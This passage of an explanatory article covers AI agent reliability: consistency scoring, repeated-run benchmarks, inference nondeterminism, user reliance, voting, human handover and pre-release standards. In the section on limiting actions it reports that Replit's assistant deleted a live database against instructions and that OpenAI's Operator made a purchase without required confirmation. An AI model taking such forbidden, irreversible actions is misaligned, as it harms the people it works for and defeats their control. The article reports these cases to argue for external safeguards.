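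- Predictability, in the narrow sense of whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it has succeeded.
- Safety: how often it breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

If p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed, its outcome consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five runs or in none of them. A task solved in four of the five runs scores 0.36, and one solved in three scores 0.04. An agent that solves the same six of ten tasks in every run therefore scores 1, while an agent that solves every task in three of five runs scores 0.04, although both succeed 60% of the time.

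A high consistency score doesn't mean that an agent performs well. According to Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* results page, Claude 3 Haiku solved only 20.5% of the airline tasks but had an outcome consistency of 0.76. It scored that high because it failed so steadily. The score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time overall can't score below 0.36, while one that succeeds half the time can score 0. Testing with only five runs also makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. If the agent succeeds half the time on a task, five runs can't split evenly, and its average score will be 0.2 instead of 0.

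### Two years of models

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues think the fixed tools and rules of the airline tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

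The apparent size of the improvement depends on the scale. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, lists overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. From the least reliable agent to the most reliable, the shortfall from a perfect score drops by 58%, while the failure rate drops by 70%, so reliability lags on this measure, but not by a huge margin. Outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An early draft of the study reported lower consistency figures because its formula scored every task with mixed results as 0, which the researchers later corrected.

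Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error. They had more trouble when researchers reworded a request. Most of the leading models still succeeded on the reworded airline tasks, but several models' accuracy fell sharply on GAIA. An agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search, and each later step then builds on the first misunderstanding.

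The agents also tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. Even when the result is right, this matters to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did or an engineer who has to undo it.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. But a well-calibrated agent may still give no sign of which results to check. For example, an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of one success and one failure, and measured how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate one scored 0.54.

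Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can approach a task in more ways, so its runs differ more. The gap may also be partly due to how consistency is scored, because a small model that nearly always fails gets a high score, which drops as the model starts to solve some tasks some of the time. The agent with the lowest outcome consistency in the tracker, 0.55, succeeded 50% of the time, while the least accurate agent had a consistency of 0.80.

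Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. Its two benchmarks cover few of the tasks people give to agents. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and a different one might give different results. A language model judged the safety violations and could be wrong. The choice of measures is also partly subjective.

### What newer models do every time

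Tests of newer models also show a wide gap between the tasks an agent can complete once and those it completes every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks.

| Model | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Estimated chance of 20 successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
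| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

A model that solves a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of solving it 20 times in a row. The last column averages this chance over all the tasks, so a task that a model occasionally fails still adds something. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 8.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are not in the table, did much better than the models that are, with estimated average chances of 47.5% and 46.9%. GPT-6 Astra was only fifth in average accuracy, at 58.3%, so most of its successes must have come from tasks that it rarely or never failed. A user who knew which tasks those were could delegate them with some confidence.

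The choice between two strong agents can depend on whether the user can check several attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar software, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 9, so GPT-6 Astra is the better choice for someone who will use the first result.

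Tests that run each task once can't show whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 every time. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models on long sequences of requests to online services. The models' scores differed by only 7 percentage points when one success in five runs was enough, but by 44 when all five runs had to succeed.

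More capable models are sometimes much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had two models diagnose the causes of faults, with three attempts at each case. Depending on the method, the weaker model, Luna, got 32% to 36% of cases right on some attempts and wrong on others. For the stronger model, Sol, the figure was only 7% or 8%. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, so its advantage was mostly that it more reliably solved cases Luna could already solve.

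On some narrow tasks, models already show no variation between runs that a small test can detect. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted data from technical documents and passed all 25 checks on every repeat.

### Easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the common assumption that a system able to solve hard problems will also solve easy ones. It uses 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

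The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

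Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions are also harder for models than everyday ones, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed in four tries. The results therefore don't show how often a model fails on the easy questions people normally ask. But a user still can't safely infer success on an easy question from success on a hard one, especially when the question includes a picture. The exam also tests single answers, whereas an agent that misreads one screenshot may act on the mistake for many steps.

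### Why the same request gets different answers

A model's answers vary even when developers set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times.

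The same request can get different responses because rounding can decide which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the rounding varies with other users' traffic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and it splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control.

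In the Feynman experiment, all 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City", and the texts diverged from there. The effect is worse for models that reason before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought and change the model's accuracy. Changing the number or type of chips had similar effects.

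Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This slows generation. In a test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Faults in the surrounding software can make a model look erratic. In the data-extraction test, the open model Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15 of the 25 checks on three repeats. The researchers traced this to a known problem with how the model's reasoning mode interacted with the program that ran it. With reasoning switched off, it passed 25, 24 and 24. An agent that uses live web pages or deals with customers will also receive different inputs each time, which no change to the server can prevent.

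An agent can be unpredictable even if it always gives the same output for the same input, and predictable even if its wording varies. Suppose an agent books the right flight every time someone asks for one "departing Friday morning", and the wrong one every time someone asks for one "leaving on Friday AM". A company that tested only the first wording would be surprised by the second result. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct answers to where Feynman was born, so an observer could predict the model's answer without predicting its exact words. Similarly, users of a refund agent care whether it pays the right amount, but seldom whether it phrases the email the same way each time.

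### How people respond to mistakes

Whether an agent's failures do damage depends partly on when people choose to rely on it. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 adults in the United States ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. Each participant saw one, three or five failures, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules gave them a reason to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

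| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Reward × success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

People relied less on a tool that failed more often, but their bids fell by only 6 cents, while the value of using it, based on the demonstration, fell by 20 cents. They also bid less than that value at every error rate, with the largest gap at the lowest. This isn't clear evidence that they misjudged the tool, because they had to write their own descriptions and may have doubted they could do it well, and some people dislike gambling even at good odds.

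Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, because they are more surprising. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They suggest that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses if the pattern is clear enough to learn, much as people rely on calculators even though calculators are very unlike people. The experiment didn't test this directly, because the failures followed an equally simple pattern in both groups and no participant saw a tool that failed at random.

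*From Use to Oversight* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which users with a mistaken idea of a system's abilities either relied on it too much or distrusted it without good reason. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes evidence that people give visible failures more weight than successes. It also mentions an experiment in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became warier of all AI systems, and generalised less from the same behaviour by a person.

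It is harder to judge from a few trials how reliable an erratic agent is. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of succeeding in ten trials in a row. A user who sees ten successes in a row may stop checking the agent's work, which in the opening example would turn a gain of 60 per hundred tasks into a loss of 10.

### Voting

Designers can have an agent do a task several times and take the most common answer. If each run is right 80% of the time and the runs are independent, the majority of five is right 94% of the time, but this takes five times the computation. If each run is right only 40% of the time and the wrong runs all agree, the majority is right 32% of the time. Voting makes the agent more consistent in both cases, but in the second it also makes the agent wrong more often.

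Runs of the same model are rarely independent, because they share the same training. Predictions that assume independence can be very inaccurate. In Wan and colleagues' results, models completed sequences of 20 connected subtasks 33 percentage points more often than multiplying their success rates on the separate subtasks would predict. Many sequences could be finished without doing every subtask separately, which probably explains some of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues list voting among models with shared weaknesses as an open research problem. Using models from different developers may help, if their mistakes differ.

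Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct pieces of software rarely have identical code, so a designer has to test them instead of counting votes.

Letting a model work in several steps doesn't guarantee consistency either. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), six models wrote programs for 17 engineering simulations. All six were more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts when they used a simple agent program than when they wrote the code in one pass, but their results weren't always more consistent.

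### Handing over to a person

An agent can state how confident it is, and the system can pass the doubtful cases to a person. How much this helps depends on how well the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose the agent that fails ten tasks in a hundred at random marks 20 results as doubtful, and 8 of the 10 failures are among them. If the user accepts the other 80 results, she gains 78 from the successes and loses 20 from the 2 failures, a net gain of 58. Checking the 20 doubtful results adds 12 from the successes, minus 6 for the checking, a net gain of 6. Her total is 64, slightly better than the 60 she gets by checking everything. If the doubtful results include only 5 of the failures, her total is 34, and she should check everything instead.

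Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that many agents are closer to the second case, particularly on open-ended tasks. The agents they tested rated their confidence only after finishing. A rating at that point is useful for a report that someone will read before using, but it comes too late to stop a payment.

An agent that gives no sign of doubt when it is wrong can cost its operator money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. When the airline refused to pay, he took it to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

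Handing an agent's work over to people takes up their time, and it works only if they check it carefully. Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer usually reviews their work. The same error rate may be unacceptable in a customer-service agent whose decisions take effect immediately.

### Fixed procedures and limits on actions

Designers can replace the agent's judgement with an ordinary program for steps where mistakes are serious. In the airline tasks, the most common violation was getting an amount of money wrong. An agent could discuss the problem with the customer and find the booking, then use a program to calculate the refund. A program can also block an account from being opened until the customer has passed an identity check, so the agent cannot skip it.

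Such procedures are predictable, but they handle only the cases their designer thought of. A customer with an unusual problem may get a wrong refusal every time. Knowing where failures cluster helps designers decide where to use them. Wan and colleagues tested agents on long sequences of tasks and excluded groups of tasks that no model ever passed. In 77% of the remaining failed runs, the agent left the online services in the right state and went wrong only in reporting the answer. A fixed format for the final report, checked by a program, might prevent some of these failures without restricting the rest of the agent's work.

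Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm from failures that nobody foresees. In the opening example, suppose a limit reduces the harm from each failure from 10 to 1, perhaps because deleted files stay recoverable for a month. The user can then delegate everything to the erratic agent, without checking any tasks or predicting which will fail, and gain 80. Even if the limit also stops the agent from finishing 15 tasks it would have done correctly, she gains 65, still more than she would by checking everything.

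A limit of this kind has to come from software outside the agent that blocks the action, as Foster recommends for states that an agent must never enter. An instruction to the agent is not enough. Replit's AI assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without the required user confirmation. Blocking actions causes delays and prevents some useful ones. If a person has to approve too many harmless requests, they may also start approving them without reading.

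Designers can also limit the conditions under which an agent is used. In 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile and inconsistent in long conversations, the company limited how long conversations could be.

### Minimum standards before release

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before deploying an agent beyond trials, as aviation regulators do with aircraft systems. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged the US standards agency NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of AI testing. It also recommended reporting whether an agent fails the same tasks each time, because a developer can look for the cause of a recurring failure.

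Running an agent five times on each task can show that it is erratic, but not that it is dependable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 59% chance of passing all five runs. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a thousand attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. That is feasible for a short automated task but may be too expensive for one that takes hours. The tests also have to resemble real use, and the organisation should repeat them after any change to the model, the prompt or the tools.

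The standard should require a high rate of success on every run of the tasks the agent will actually do, because an agent that always fails would pass a test of outcome consistency alone. It should also set a separate limit on serious violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would have an excellent average. They also warn that developers could train an agent to score well without fixing its underlying faults, and that a consistent, well-calibrated agent may still pursue a goal its users don't want.

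### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could correctly claim to be certain every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that, in the limit, developers could make agents reliable just by making them more accurate, but they think today's agents are far from that limit.

How reliable an agent must be before a user can stop checking its results depends on what a failure costs. In the opening example, a check costs 0.3 and a failure costs 10, so checking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 3%. Once the agent succeeds more than 97% of the time, the user should accept its results unchecked, even if its failures are completely random. If a failure costs 1,000, she should keep checking until the agent succeeds 99.97% of the time. In a post introducing their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the requirement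 for unsupervised, high-stakes work at between 99.9% and 99.999%, and doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it.

The objection is therefore already right about some tasks. An agent that copies figures from a document correctly on every repeat doesn't need an elaborate system to predict its failures, if a rare mistake would do little harm. But the objection doesn't hold for the hard software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, where even the best model fully succeeded in only about a quarter of its runs. People also tend to give better agents harder work, which brings back failures.

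How long the gap will last is uncertain. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan calculated in early 2026 that agents would reach a perfect score on their reliability measure in about three years if scores kept rising at the same rate. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The large improvement from Luna to Sol shows that progress can be faster than their results suggest, at least on one kind of task.

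### When variety is useful

Users don't always want consistency. A writing assistant that produced the same story for every user would be a poor one, and so would a brainstorming tool that always gave the same ten ideas. An agent that tries different routes may also get past an obstacle that would stop an agent with a fixed plan. During training, varied behavior helps a model discover better strategies.

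Variety is mostly useful in output that a person or program will sort through before it has any effect. Claude Opus 5.5's less regular results on the software tasks help a developer who can run it five times and test each attempt, because at least one attempt is more likely to be right. That developer would still want every attempt to stay inside its own copy of the code. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest letting agents explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan when deployed.
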